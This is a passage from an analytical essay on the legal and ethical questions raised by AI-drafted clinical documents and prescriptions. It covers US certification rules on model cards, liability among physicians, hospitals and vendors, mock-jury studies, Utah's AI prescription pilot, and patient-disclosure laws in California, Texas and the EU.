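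The scheme also depends on the reviewer noticing the error. Because the treating physician may have written the discharge report herself, tracing an omission to its source could mean admitting her own mistake. Pelizzari and colleagues reduce both problems by having independent experts reread a sample of documents after about 30%, 60% and 100% of the planned cases. If the experts find repeated hallucinations about treatment or repeated missing follow-up, the team will reconsider the system before enrolling more patients. The protocol sets no number of errors that would trigger this, on the grounds that no established benchmarks exist for such a system. That is understandable in a first study, but it leaves much to the judgment of the people who built the software.

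The Brescia design also includes software that compares the written discharge report with the recorded conversation and lists omissions and inconsistencies for the physician. This may prove more valuable than the categories. If the physician told the man to have his blood tested on Monday but nobody wrote it down, a check against the written record would miss the instruction, because only the recording contains it.

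Privacy protections can also make errors harder to trace. The Brescia software holds the source documents only in temporary memory while it writes, which limits what an intruder could steal. An investigator trying to reconstruct a draft would therefore depend on copies the hospital kept elsewhere.

### Federal rules on AI transparency

A hospital can log what its own staff do, but it depends on the vendor for much of what it knows about the model. In the United States, some of that information has come from a federal requirement that is now ending. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria that health record software must meet for federal certification. Medicare's payment rules push hospitals to buy certified software, and 99% reported having it in 2024, so a change in the criteria affects nearly every hospital.

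An earlier rule, HTI-1, required certified record systems to supply what the industry calls a model card for AI that supports clinical decisions. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the card's contents, including the tool's developer and funder, its intended uses, the uses it is unsuitable for, and descriptions of the data used to train and test it. The card also had to give the dates of release and any revision. Clinicians had to be able to read this information in plain language from within the record, and vendors had until the end of 2024 to comply.

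In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing model cards as part of a much larger deregulation, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the audit report criterion was among those marked for removal, so a hospital could have lost a federal guarantee of its audit tools as well as the model cards.

ONC argued that the cards had shown no clinical benefit. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office also cited the White House's policy of loosening AI rules. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians never looked at the information. Supporters outside government complained about the cost to vendors. Ryan Howells of Leavitt Partners, which advises digital health companies, said the old rules burdened makers of health record software far too heavily. The administration hoped that lighter rules would bring more competitors into a market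 where, by one 2022 count, two companies supplied more than 70% of hospitals.

The American Hospital Association wanted to keep the cards, arguing that hospitals have long struggled with AI tools whose workings they can't see and that the cards explain how a tool was "designed, developed, tested, evaluated and should be used". The American College of Physicians warned that less clarity could weaken clinicians' trust and raise the cost of liability. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, which makes record systems, told reporters that the vendors in her trade group held many different views, although the group thought companies should be open about the data behind an AI tool's recommendations.

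The card can be useful even if most clinicians ignore it, so low readership is a weaker argument against it than it seems. The people who need it are those who choose the software, monitor it and investigate when it fails, and there might be only ten of them in a hospital. A physician with a full waiting room has little reason to read about training data, and she probably shouldn't have to.

However, the cards were of limited use for tracing errors, because a model card describes a product and an investigator needs to know what the product did in a particular patient's case. The card for the discharge software might have listed a recent revision or a warning that the tool was unsuitable for planning drug monitoring, but it could not have shown whether the draft for the man on warfarin included his blood test.

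ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*, and published the final rule on October 28, 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34. The requirements for model cards and for managing the risks of predictive AI end on December 28, 2026. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria, which cover audit reports, but plans to reconsider its approach to them in a later rule.

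An investigator therefore loses the less useful of the two protections. Vendors may still publish model cards voluntarily, but hospitals that want them guaranteed will have to require them by contract. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) makes this point about the removed requirements in general. Commenters had warned ONC that vendors might sell some of the removed functions as extras. ONC replied that customers probably pay for them already and might now see the price separately. It also assumed that vendors would invest their savings instead of lowering prices.

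A hospital negotiating such a contract could ask for more than the old rule gave it, including advance notice of model changes, a version number on every draft and access to the vendor's logs after an injury. All three would have helped with the warfarin case. A large hospital group can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not have anyone on staff who knows what to ask for.

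Contracts can also limit openness. HealthDay describes a study that compared 11 AI note-taking products for possible use by the Veterans Health Administration. The products performed worse than people across five simulated visits, and the researchers were particularly concerned about omissions. They withheld the vendors' names for "contractual reasons", so a hospital that uses one of the 11 can't tell from the study how its product performed.

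ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). It is unclear whether the office will propose new transparency requirements. If it does, a requirement to keep the unedited draft and the model version with each signed document would help investigators more than restoring the cards.

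## Who is legally responsible for an approved draft

Tracing an error to its source doesn't settle who owes the injured patient compensation. US law gives the patient three main ways to seek it. The patient can sue the physician for negligence, the hospital for its own or its staff's negligence, or the software's developer for selling a defective product. The patient can pursue all three at once, and states differ in how they divide the damages.

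### Physician, hospital and developer

In a negligence claim, the patient has to prove that the physician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. The standard is what a reasonably careful physician would have done in the same circumstances, so a wrong decision isn't automatically negligent. A physician who signs a plan drafted by software adopts it as their own, and the same standard applies.

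An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many hospital physicians are contractors, but courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if the patient reasonably believed the physician worked for it. That could matter at Care Connect, where patients use the hospital group's app but may see a physician the software company recruited.

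Many states also let patients sue a hospital for its own carelessness, such as hiring an incompetent surgeon or neglecting its equipment. Buying a drafting system without testing it, or ignoring repeated complaints about it, looks similar, but courts could reject the analogy.

The claim against the developer is the least certain. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) explains another possible defense, the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, a drug company that properly warns the prescriber doesn't also have to warn the patient, because the prescriber knows the patient and can pass on what matters. A company whose software advises physicians could claim the same protection.

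The learned intermediary doctrine covers only failures to warn, so a patient could still argue that the software was badly designed. Some scholars also doubt that a physician can act as an intermediary for software whose reasoning she can't see.

### One wrong dose in four versions

Suppose a 78-year-old man takes digoxin for an irregular heartbeat. His kidneys, which clear the drug from the body, have been getting worse, and his daily dose should now fall from 250 micrograms to 125. He goes on taking 250, the drug builds up, and he ends up in intensive care with a dangerous heart rhythm. His best claim depends on how he came to get the wrong dose:

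| What happened | Claim against the physician | Claim against the hospital | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft says 250 and she signs it unread | Strong | Strong if it employs her | Possible, but the developer will blame her |
| The draft says 250 and shows an old kidney test as new. She checks the dose against that test and signs | Weak if her check was reasonable | Depends on whether it knew of the fault | His best chance, but the law is unsettled |
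| The draft says 125 and she changes it to 250 | Strong unless she had a good reason | Strong if it employs her | Very weak |
| An AI agent renews 250 without a physician | Possible if a physician supervises the service | Possible if the hospital runs the service | His best chance, with no intermediary to blame |

Signing a plan unread is very hard to defend, but the patient also has to show that reading it would have prevented the injury. If the unread draft contained the mislabeled kidney test, the physician's lawyer could argue that a careful reader would have approved the same dose. Her failure to read the plan, though her most serious lapse, might then not be the legal cause of the injury.

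If she did check the dose, both sides will argue about what a reasonable check involves. A physician who renews digoxin without opening the laboratory results has probably fallen short if her colleagues normally open them. If most careful physicians rely on the value in the draft, she probably hasn't fallen short. Studies in which most reviewers miss planted errors could help her by suggesting that other competent physicians would also have missed this one. They could also hurt the hospital, because it had reason to know that its main safeguard was weak.

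The patient is most likely to receive no compensation in this case, because the physician was careful, the hospital may not have known about the fault, and the claim against the developer could fail on any of several unsettled points of law.

When a physician overrides a correct draft, a provenance record can be damaging evidence because it shows that she had the right dose in front of her. She may have had a good reason, for instance that the patient's heart had raced on a lower dose. Etkin and Joralemon advise clinicians to document why they accept or reject a tool's suggestion. A line written that day would be more convincing than her memory two years later.

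When no physician is involved, the developer loses the intermediary defense. Etkin and Joralemon report that courts have consistently held that the manufacturer then owes its duty directly to the patient. For AI developers, however, it is unsettled whether the patient must prove carelessness or only a defect.

What counts as reasonable care may also change. If AI tools become good enough, a physician could be negligent simply for not consulting one. Etkin and Joralemon argue that physicians may soon have a duty to ask whether patients have taken advice from a chatbot. Existing rules require hospitals to ask which medicines a patient takes, but this can miss a drug the patient stopped taking on a chatbot's advice. An AI agent that interviews patients could ask about chatbot advice too, with little extra effort.

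### What the courts have decided

There is very little case law on who is responsible for an approved draft. In June, Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reported on whether the company behind an AI prescriber bears the same responsibility as a physician. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said courts had not worked that out, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

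The closest cases concern chatbots that people used without a clinician. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot could count as a product in a defective-design claim, despite disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The ruling was preliminary and let the case continue, but the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful-death suit filed in a California court in August 2025, led to further suits with similar legal theories.

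*Garcia* and *Raine* make it easier to call software a product, which helps the patient whose digoxin an AI agent renewed without a physician. They help much less if a physician signed, because the developer can then argue that she was supposed to catch the error. Neither case involved a clinician in that position.

### How contracts shift the cost

The hospital and the vendor can agree in advance who will ultimately pay for a claim. They usually do this with an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses, and a cap on how much either side can owe. Their contract generally doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it.

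Suppose a court awards the man on digoxin $1 million, the hospital pays, and the software was 60% to blame. Without a cap on the vendor's liability, the hospital might recover $600,000 from the vendor. If the contract caps that liability at one year's fees of $150,000, the hospital and its insurer bear the remaining $850,000. A contract can also require a clinician to review every draft as a condition of the vendor's promise to indemnify the hospital, so the hospital could lose that indemnity if a physician signs a draft without reading it.

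Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told AJMC (2026) that he expects companies that develop AI tools to be better able to protect themselves from liability. That seems likely for large vendors, which can offer small hospitals a standard contract and refuse to change it. Liability alone may therefore not push developers to make drafts safer. A vendor that pays at most $150,000 for a $1 million injury has a weak financial incentive to prevent it, although damage to its reputation could cost it far more.

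### How mock jurors assign blame

If a case goes to trial in the United States, a jury usually decides whether the physician acted reasonably, and the likely verdict also influences settlements. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who treats a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either follows the advice or gives the other dose, which makes four versions, and the patient is harmed in all of them. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

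Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in the final analysis. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, not on juries. Higher ratings mean less blame:

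| AI's advice and the physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Physicians who rejected standard advice got the lowest rating in every group. Their situation is close to that of the physician who overrides a correct digoxin dose. A physician who rejected the nonstandard dose and gave the standard one gained no clear protection, even though following standard care is traditionally the safest defense. In 2020, US adults rated her slightly below the physician who accepted the nonstandard dose.

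Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies recruited through different survey companies, which could also explain some of the change. Both studies are older than the software hospitals now use.

A real jury would also hear expert witnesses, and an expert who explained why five times the usual dose of a toxic drug is dangerous might well change the ratings in the second row. Every physician in these scenarios considered the advice and made a choice, so the results are weak evidence about a physician who signed a draft without reading it.

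Experiments about radiologists come closer to the case of a missed error. Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a radiologist overlooked an abnormality, one a brain bleed and the other a problem in the chest. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes five versions of each case, one without AI and four with different information about the AI. Participants blamed the radiologist more if the AI had found what she missed. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that this blame was reduced when participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

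In a follow-up study, 282 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist dismissed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it than if she had also read it on her own first.

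In this experiment, the patient was injured whether or not the physician read the scan first, though reading it first may still be good practice. Hospitals could adopt a workflow because it looks careful to a jury, without checking whether it catches more errors.

The experiments also suggest that a physician who wants to avoid blame should usually follow the software's advice, which supports Toro-Tobon's concern that accepting a warning is easier to defend than overriding it. Tobia and colleagues point out that this incentive is limited because the ratings apply only after a patient is harmed. A physician who is confident that the advice is dangerous can avoid the injury, and so the lawsuit, by rejecting it.

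### Whether the physician takes the blame for the system

If jurors focus on the physician, her signature may protect everyone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

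Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters that clogged and started the accident.

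Similarly, the physician who checks digoxin against a mislabeled kidney test makes the final decision, but the vendor designed the screen, the hospital chose which results the software receives, and a manager decided how many drafts she reviews in a shift. Suing her alone would change none of that. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* predicted that if a colleague trusted the machine and a patient died by suicide, the colleague would still be at fault.

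Defenders of sign-off can reply that a patient needs one identifiable person responsible for his care. If the physician, the hospital and the vendor can each blame the others, he may spend years finding out whom to sue. A named physician can explain the decision, has insurance and can lose her license, and she has a personal reason to read the draft before she signs. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* also argues for clearly defined accountability and for pharmacists to oversee AI systems that influence medication.

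Both arguments are sound, and they conflict only if the responsible person must also pay the whole cost. A patient can have a named physician to turn to while the hospital and vendor pay for the faults they control. Employer liability already works partly this way, since hospitals usually pay for their employees' mistakes. Making the vendor pay its share is harder, because product liability for software is unsettled and contracts can cap what a hospital recovers from the vendor.

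The crumple-zone argument is weaker when the physician had real control. If she had ten minutes, a clear screen and the correct kidney result, and still signed the draft without reading it, blaming her is justified. Courts would need to know the conditions she was working under, and a hospital that sets a quota of 100 drafts a shift should expect questions about it.

### Rules on human oversight

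Regulators mostly assume that a clinician will supervise the software. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license US physicians, adopted guidance in 2024 under which physicians remain responsible for care in which they use AI. The guidance doesn't bind the individual state boards, but under it, a physician who responds to a complaint by saying that the software recommended the treatment has a weak defense. A board can discipline a physician even if no patient sues.

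The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software itself if it counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians can be excluded from this category if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A digoxin draft that shows the kidney result, its date and the dosing rule comes much closer to meeting this condition than one that lists only a dose of 250 micrograms.

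The condition concerns what the software makes possible, not what the clinician does. She could still sign a draft after five seconds, even if it displayed everything she needed. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, and Etkin and Joralemon note that the guidance assumes AI working within supervised clinical care, not chatbots that advise patients directly.

An AI agent that renews prescriptions on its own doesn't fit this assumption. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reports that the FDA declined to comment on Utah's pilot and considered the issue outside its authority. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the states or might later require the technology to comply with federal rules. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article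 on whether such a system should need FDA review as a medical device before it reaches patients.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about human supervision. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, will have to design them so that people can understand their limits and override them. The act also mentions automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short to trace an error such as a forgotten follow-up scan. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not yet apply.

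A new EU product liability directive will probably matter more to injured patients. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software as a product, which US courts are still arguing about. If a developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court can presume that the product was defective. A developer whose defective software proposed the wrong dose would owe the patient the same compensation even if someone else, such as the physician who signed the plan, contributed to the injury. The developer could then try to recover some of the money from the physician or the hospital under national law.

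### Liability in Utah

In Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah Medical Licensing Board but was speaking for himself, asked who would be liable if a renewed prescription caused harm. Mello had raised the same problem in March. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. That promise doesn't decide whether a patient gets compensation. TechTarget reports that Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. Stanford Law School's summary of her article (2026) adds that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system.

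The state has since answered part of this criticism. By October, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed three protections for patients in its pilots:

- Every prescription carries the name and license of a supervising physician.
- Companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms, and patients keep all their usual legal remedies.
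- Companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

These are improvements, but the word "broadly" still allows narrower disclaimers. Self-insurance also protects patients only if the company can pay, and a startup that injures many patients through one bad update might not be able to compensate them all.

Doctronic has bought what it describes as the first malpractice policy of its kind. Becker's Hospital Review says the policy holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The policy makes it more likely that money will be available, but an insurer normally pays only if its customer is liable, and no court has decided when an AI prescriber is liable. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) quotes a description from the pilot that a patient's lawyer might use, which says the system's assessment "mirrors the clinical decision-making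 process a licensed physician would follow". A company that describes its software this way will have trouble arguing for a lower standard.

The named physician is the most questionable of the three protections. The state says a physician approves each renewal, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. In phase three, physicians will check only 5 to 10% of renewals, so 900 to 950 of every 1,000 prescriptions bearing a physician's name will go out without anyone having reviewed them. This is close to what Elish describes, although a physician who helped write the protocol has more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had.

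The patient can sue the physician, who works for a company that must be able to pay. But the physician's name on the prescription could mislead a pharmacist or a court into thinking that she had considered this patient's kidney function. The state could avoid this by naming the company as the prescriber and the physician as the supervisor of the company's protocol.

### Licensing the software

Some reformers want to license AI systems much as states license clinicians. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that as AI tools come to work like human clinicians, health care needs common standards for deciding when the tools are ready to practice. He compares this to standardizing medical training, which protected patients from unproven practitioners.

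Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have been preparing bills on formal licenses for medical AI services, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian article based on Associated Press reporting. Many of these lawmakers are working from a template by the Cicero Institute, a nonprofit founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir.

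Licensing would suit software in some ways. A state could test a system on thousands of invented cases, limit it to certain drugs and require a new test for each major version. It could also stop every copy at once by revoking the license, whereas disciplining one physician does not stop others from making the same mistake.

But software has no career to lose, so the pressure would have to fall on the company, through fines, insurance requirements and lost sales. A useful bill would therefore specify who must compensate people injured by a licensed system. If it licensed the software without making the company liable as a physician would be, the man on digoxin could be left without compensation even though his prescriber was licensed.

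## What patients are told about the machine's part

Every prescription in Utah's AI pilots carries a supervising physician's name, but a patient can't tell from the name whether that physician read anything. Messages and treatment plans from hospitals raise the same problem. A hospital could tell its patients four separate things:

- The hospital uses AI.
- AI drafted this message or plan.
- A named clinician reviewed the draft.
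- The patient can reach a person, or refuse the AI, in a particular way.

Worried patients can ask questions after reading a general notice on a website, but they can't tell from it which of their messages came from software. Patients who know that AI drafted a plan may check it against what they told the agent. A reviewer's name gives them someone to hold responsible, and a phone number matters most when the message is wrong. Hospitals often have a legal duty to provide some of this information, but rarely all of it.

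### California's notice and its exemption

California's rule has been in force since January 1, 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a hospital, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters don't count. The patient has to learn that generative AI produced the communication, and the position of the notice depends on the medium:

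- In a letter or email, it appears prominently at the beginning.
- In an online chat or a video, it stays on the screen throughout.
- In a phone call, the patient hears it at the start and the end.

The communication must also explain how to reach a human provider or another appropriate person. Hospitals and clinics that break the rule face action from the state's licensing authorities, while the medical board handles violations by physicians.

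None of this applies if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. Legislators added that exemption during debate on the bill (Medical Board of California, 2024). The reviewer doesn't have to be a physician or know the patient. The law doesn't define "read and reviewed" or require the hospital to keep a record of the review. The exemption also removes the duty to explain how to reach a person, although a patient can usually reply to a message from a clinician.

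Nobody can review what an AI agent says in a live conversation before the patient hears it, so the exemption is unlikely to cover AI phone calls and chats. Hospitals therefore have to tell patients when they are talking to an AI, which many would recognize anyway. They don't have to disclose that AI drafted a message with a physician's name on it, even though patients have little chance of recognizing this themselves.

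### Two identical replies

Suppose two women at different California clinics are on the second day of an antibiotic for a urinary infection. Both write that the burning has not stopped and one side of their back has started to hurt. Software drafts the same reply to both, advising them to keep taking the antibiotic because symptoms often take two or three days to settle. The draft ignores the back pain, which could mean the infection has reached the kidneys.

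One clinic automatically sends a patient an AI-drafted reply, with a notice at the top that AI wrote it and a number to call. At another clinic, a physician approves the draft after five seconds, so it arrives under the physician's name with no notice. The second reply is no safer than the first, but the patient has less reason to question it.

If the physician had read the draft properly and added a question about fever, the missing notice would hardly matter. The value of the exemption therefore depends on the quality of the review. If 30 of 1,000 drafts contained a serious error and reviewers caught a third of them, as in the Baltimore-Washington simulation, about 20 patients would receive a faulty reply with no sign that software wrote it.

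Five seconds may not be enough to count as reading. But a regulator would need the clinic's logs to prove it, and a patient who doesn't know AI was used is unlikely to complain.

One advantage of the exemption is that it gives hospitals that dislike AI labels a reason to have a clinician review every clinical message. Requiring labels on all messages, reviewed or not, would remove that reason. California could keep the incentive but tighten the exemption, for instance by limiting it to hospitals that test how many planted errors their reviewers catch.

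The state has since tried to protect clinicians' judgment, but without giving patients more information. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows that a second law passed on September 30, 2026. Hospitals will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care, and may not let AI independently perform clinical work that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

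The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, wanted it to require more than sign-off. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) reports the association's view that a "human in the loop" who merely supervises or approves the software's decisions is a false promise. The April version of the bill required clinicians to exercise independent judgment when they approved a decision based on AI. The final law requires only that they remain able to exercise it. The physician who approved the reply in five seconds would arguably meet that standard, having been able to change the reply.

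AB 1979 could make the labeled reply unlawful. Advising a patient with new back pain to continue an antibiotic probably takes professional judgment, so a clinic may no longer be allowed to send that advice automatically, with or without a notice. The unlabeled reply would remain legal as long as the physician's five-second check counted as a review.

### Texas, Utah and Europe

| Law | When the patient must be told | Notice on a draft that a physician approved? |
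|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a communication about the patient's health | No |
| Texas, HB 149 | AI has a part in care, or the patient interacts with it, depending on the reading | Disputed |
| Texas, SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from the record | Yes |
| Utah's AI law | A regulated professional uses AI in providing services | Unclear |
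| EU AI Act | The patient interacts directly with AI | Probably not |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | A clinician uses AI in the patient's care | Yes |

The Texas Legislature (2025) passed HB 149, effective January 1, 2026. A provider that uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" must disclose this to the patient by the first day of that service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, takes this to cover AI in any health care service and notes that a link to a web page is enough. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes a narrower duty, which arises when the patient "interacts with an artificial intelligence system".

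The woman whose physician approved the draft may be entitled to a notice under the law firm's reading, but perhaps not under the medical association's, because she thinks she is writing to her physician. Even under the law firm's broader reading, she might receive only a general notice on her first day as a patient, months before the message arrives.

Texas's SB 1188 is clearer and requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review the records it creates and tell their patients they use it. An official analysis for the Texas Legislature counts recommendations on a course of treatment as a diagnostic purpose if they draw on the patient's record. Penalties run from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation. Physicians in Texas therefore have to disclose an AI treatment plan even if they review it, whereas in California review removes the need to disclose.

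National Law Review notes that SB 1188 doesn't specify the notice's content or whether it should be spoken or written. It also describes Utah's AI law as requiring professionals in regulated occupations, including health care, to disclose prominently that they use AI in their services. Utah has amended that law since 2024, so the current duty may be narrower.

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules on human oversight but not its main transparency duty. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the legal and ethical issues, reports that since August 2, 2026, patients must be told when they interact directly with an AI system. A physician's message based on an AI draft probably falls outside that duty. Italy also requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

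Federal action could still override the state laws, and the White House has pressed for a single national AI policy. However, when AB 1979 passed at the end of September, its official summary still described California's notice as an existing requirement.

### What hospitals tell patients

Few hospitals have published the wording of their labels, but Duke University Health System in North Carolina has. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked members of Duke's patient advisory committee to rank five possible labels. Of the 893 who answered, 33% ranked this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That label was also the shortest, and the researchers reported that Duke was adopting it.

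Clinicians and patient experience experts had written all five labels to disclose the AI while keeping patients comfortable. The winning label may put slightly too much weight on comfort. It credits the physician with writing the message, which is misleading if she only approved it, and "automated tools" could mean a spell-checker. It also doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the draft. A clearer label, three words shorter than Duke's, would be "AI drafted this message. Dr. T. read and approved it." A hospital should use it only when Dr. T. has read the message, because a false claim of review is worse than no label.

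A hospital can instead rely on a general notice in its portal or admission forms, but patients are less likely to see it, let alone connect it with a particular message. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that such forms have become so long that patients rarely read or understand them, and that patients usually must accept the terms or go elsewhere for care. However, when Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patient and family advisers at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey for *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, the advisers preferred to hear about AI well before a stressful moment. One thought a single disclosure per setting was enough.

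Hospitals can also say nothing, and in California this is lawful for any message that a clinician has reviewed. It's hard to know how common this is, because the national surveys cover hospitals' use of AI and not what they tell patients. Pew found that nearly half of US adults don't know whether AI has played a part in their care, which could be because hospitals don't tell them or because they don't read the notices.

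Care Connect patients know that they are typing to an AI agent, but KFF Health News doesn't report whether they learn that the software also suggests a plan to the physician. A patient who knew this could ask whether the physician agreed with the suggestion and why.

Doctronic's users in Utah can easily tell that they are dealing with an AI, but not what part a physician plays. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the phases of review on its website but doesn't show what users see in the app. A man who renews his blood pressure medicine in phase one and again in phase three could receive two identical prescriptions with the same physician's name, though a physician approved only the first. The app could tell him before he pays, "No physician will check this renewal before you collect it."

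### Whether a reviewed draft needs a label

The law leaves many hospitals free to choose what to tell patients, so the ethical arguments matter. Two examples show what they imply. In one, a physician approves an AI-drafted reply telling a man that his usual blood pressure medicine is ready at the pharmacy. In the other, software reads a woman's scans and biopsy results and drafts a plan for chemotherapy followed by surgery, which her oncologist approves.

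One argument for disclosure is that patients have a right to information that bears on their choices, even if it makes them less satisfied. Cavalier and colleagues add that physicians already know far more than their patients, and that hiding the use of AI would widen the gap. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that even the best opaque AI systems carry risks of cyberattack, systematic bias and assumptions that don't fit the individual patient. He argues that a physician who withholds these risks from a patient will, in some circumstances, undermine the patient's consent or fail in a duty to warn.

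This argument is strong for the cancer plan. If the software was trained mostly on data from younger patients and the woman is 81, she has good reason to ask whether chemotherapy suits her. The argument is weaker for the refill reply, where the man has already chosen the medicine and has little left to consent to. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, whom Cavalier and colleagues cite, also doubts that a bare notice means much to patients, while a full technical explanation may overwhelm them.

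Michelle Mello and her colleagues favor telling patients about some AI tools but not others. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarizes their view that telling patients about every tool is impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust. The usual criteria for selective disclosure are how much harm the tool could do and whether the patient can act on the information. The case of the woman with cancer meets both, because a bad plan could kill her and she can seek a second opinion. The man's refill request meets neither, unless the reply also changes his dose.

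US law on informed consent works in a similar way. Physicians have to disclose material information before treatment. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some states judge materiality by what a reasonable physician would disclose, and others by what a reasonable patient would consider significant. The patient-based test gives the woman with cancer a better claim, especially since surveys show that patients want to know about AI. But there is little case law, and Sara Gerke of the University of Illinois says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

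The weakness of selective disclosure is that the hospital decides which uses matter. It may consider a reply to a refill request trivial without knowing that the patient stopped taking the medicine last month because it made him dizzy. He might have read the reply more critically if he had known that software wrote it.

Opponents of labels argue that a reviewed draft is the clinician's own message. Physicians don't tell patients when they consult a colleague or look something up. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. Some patients agree. "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," a participant said in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Another participant wanted to know because the physician's opinion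 would also reflect the AI's influence.

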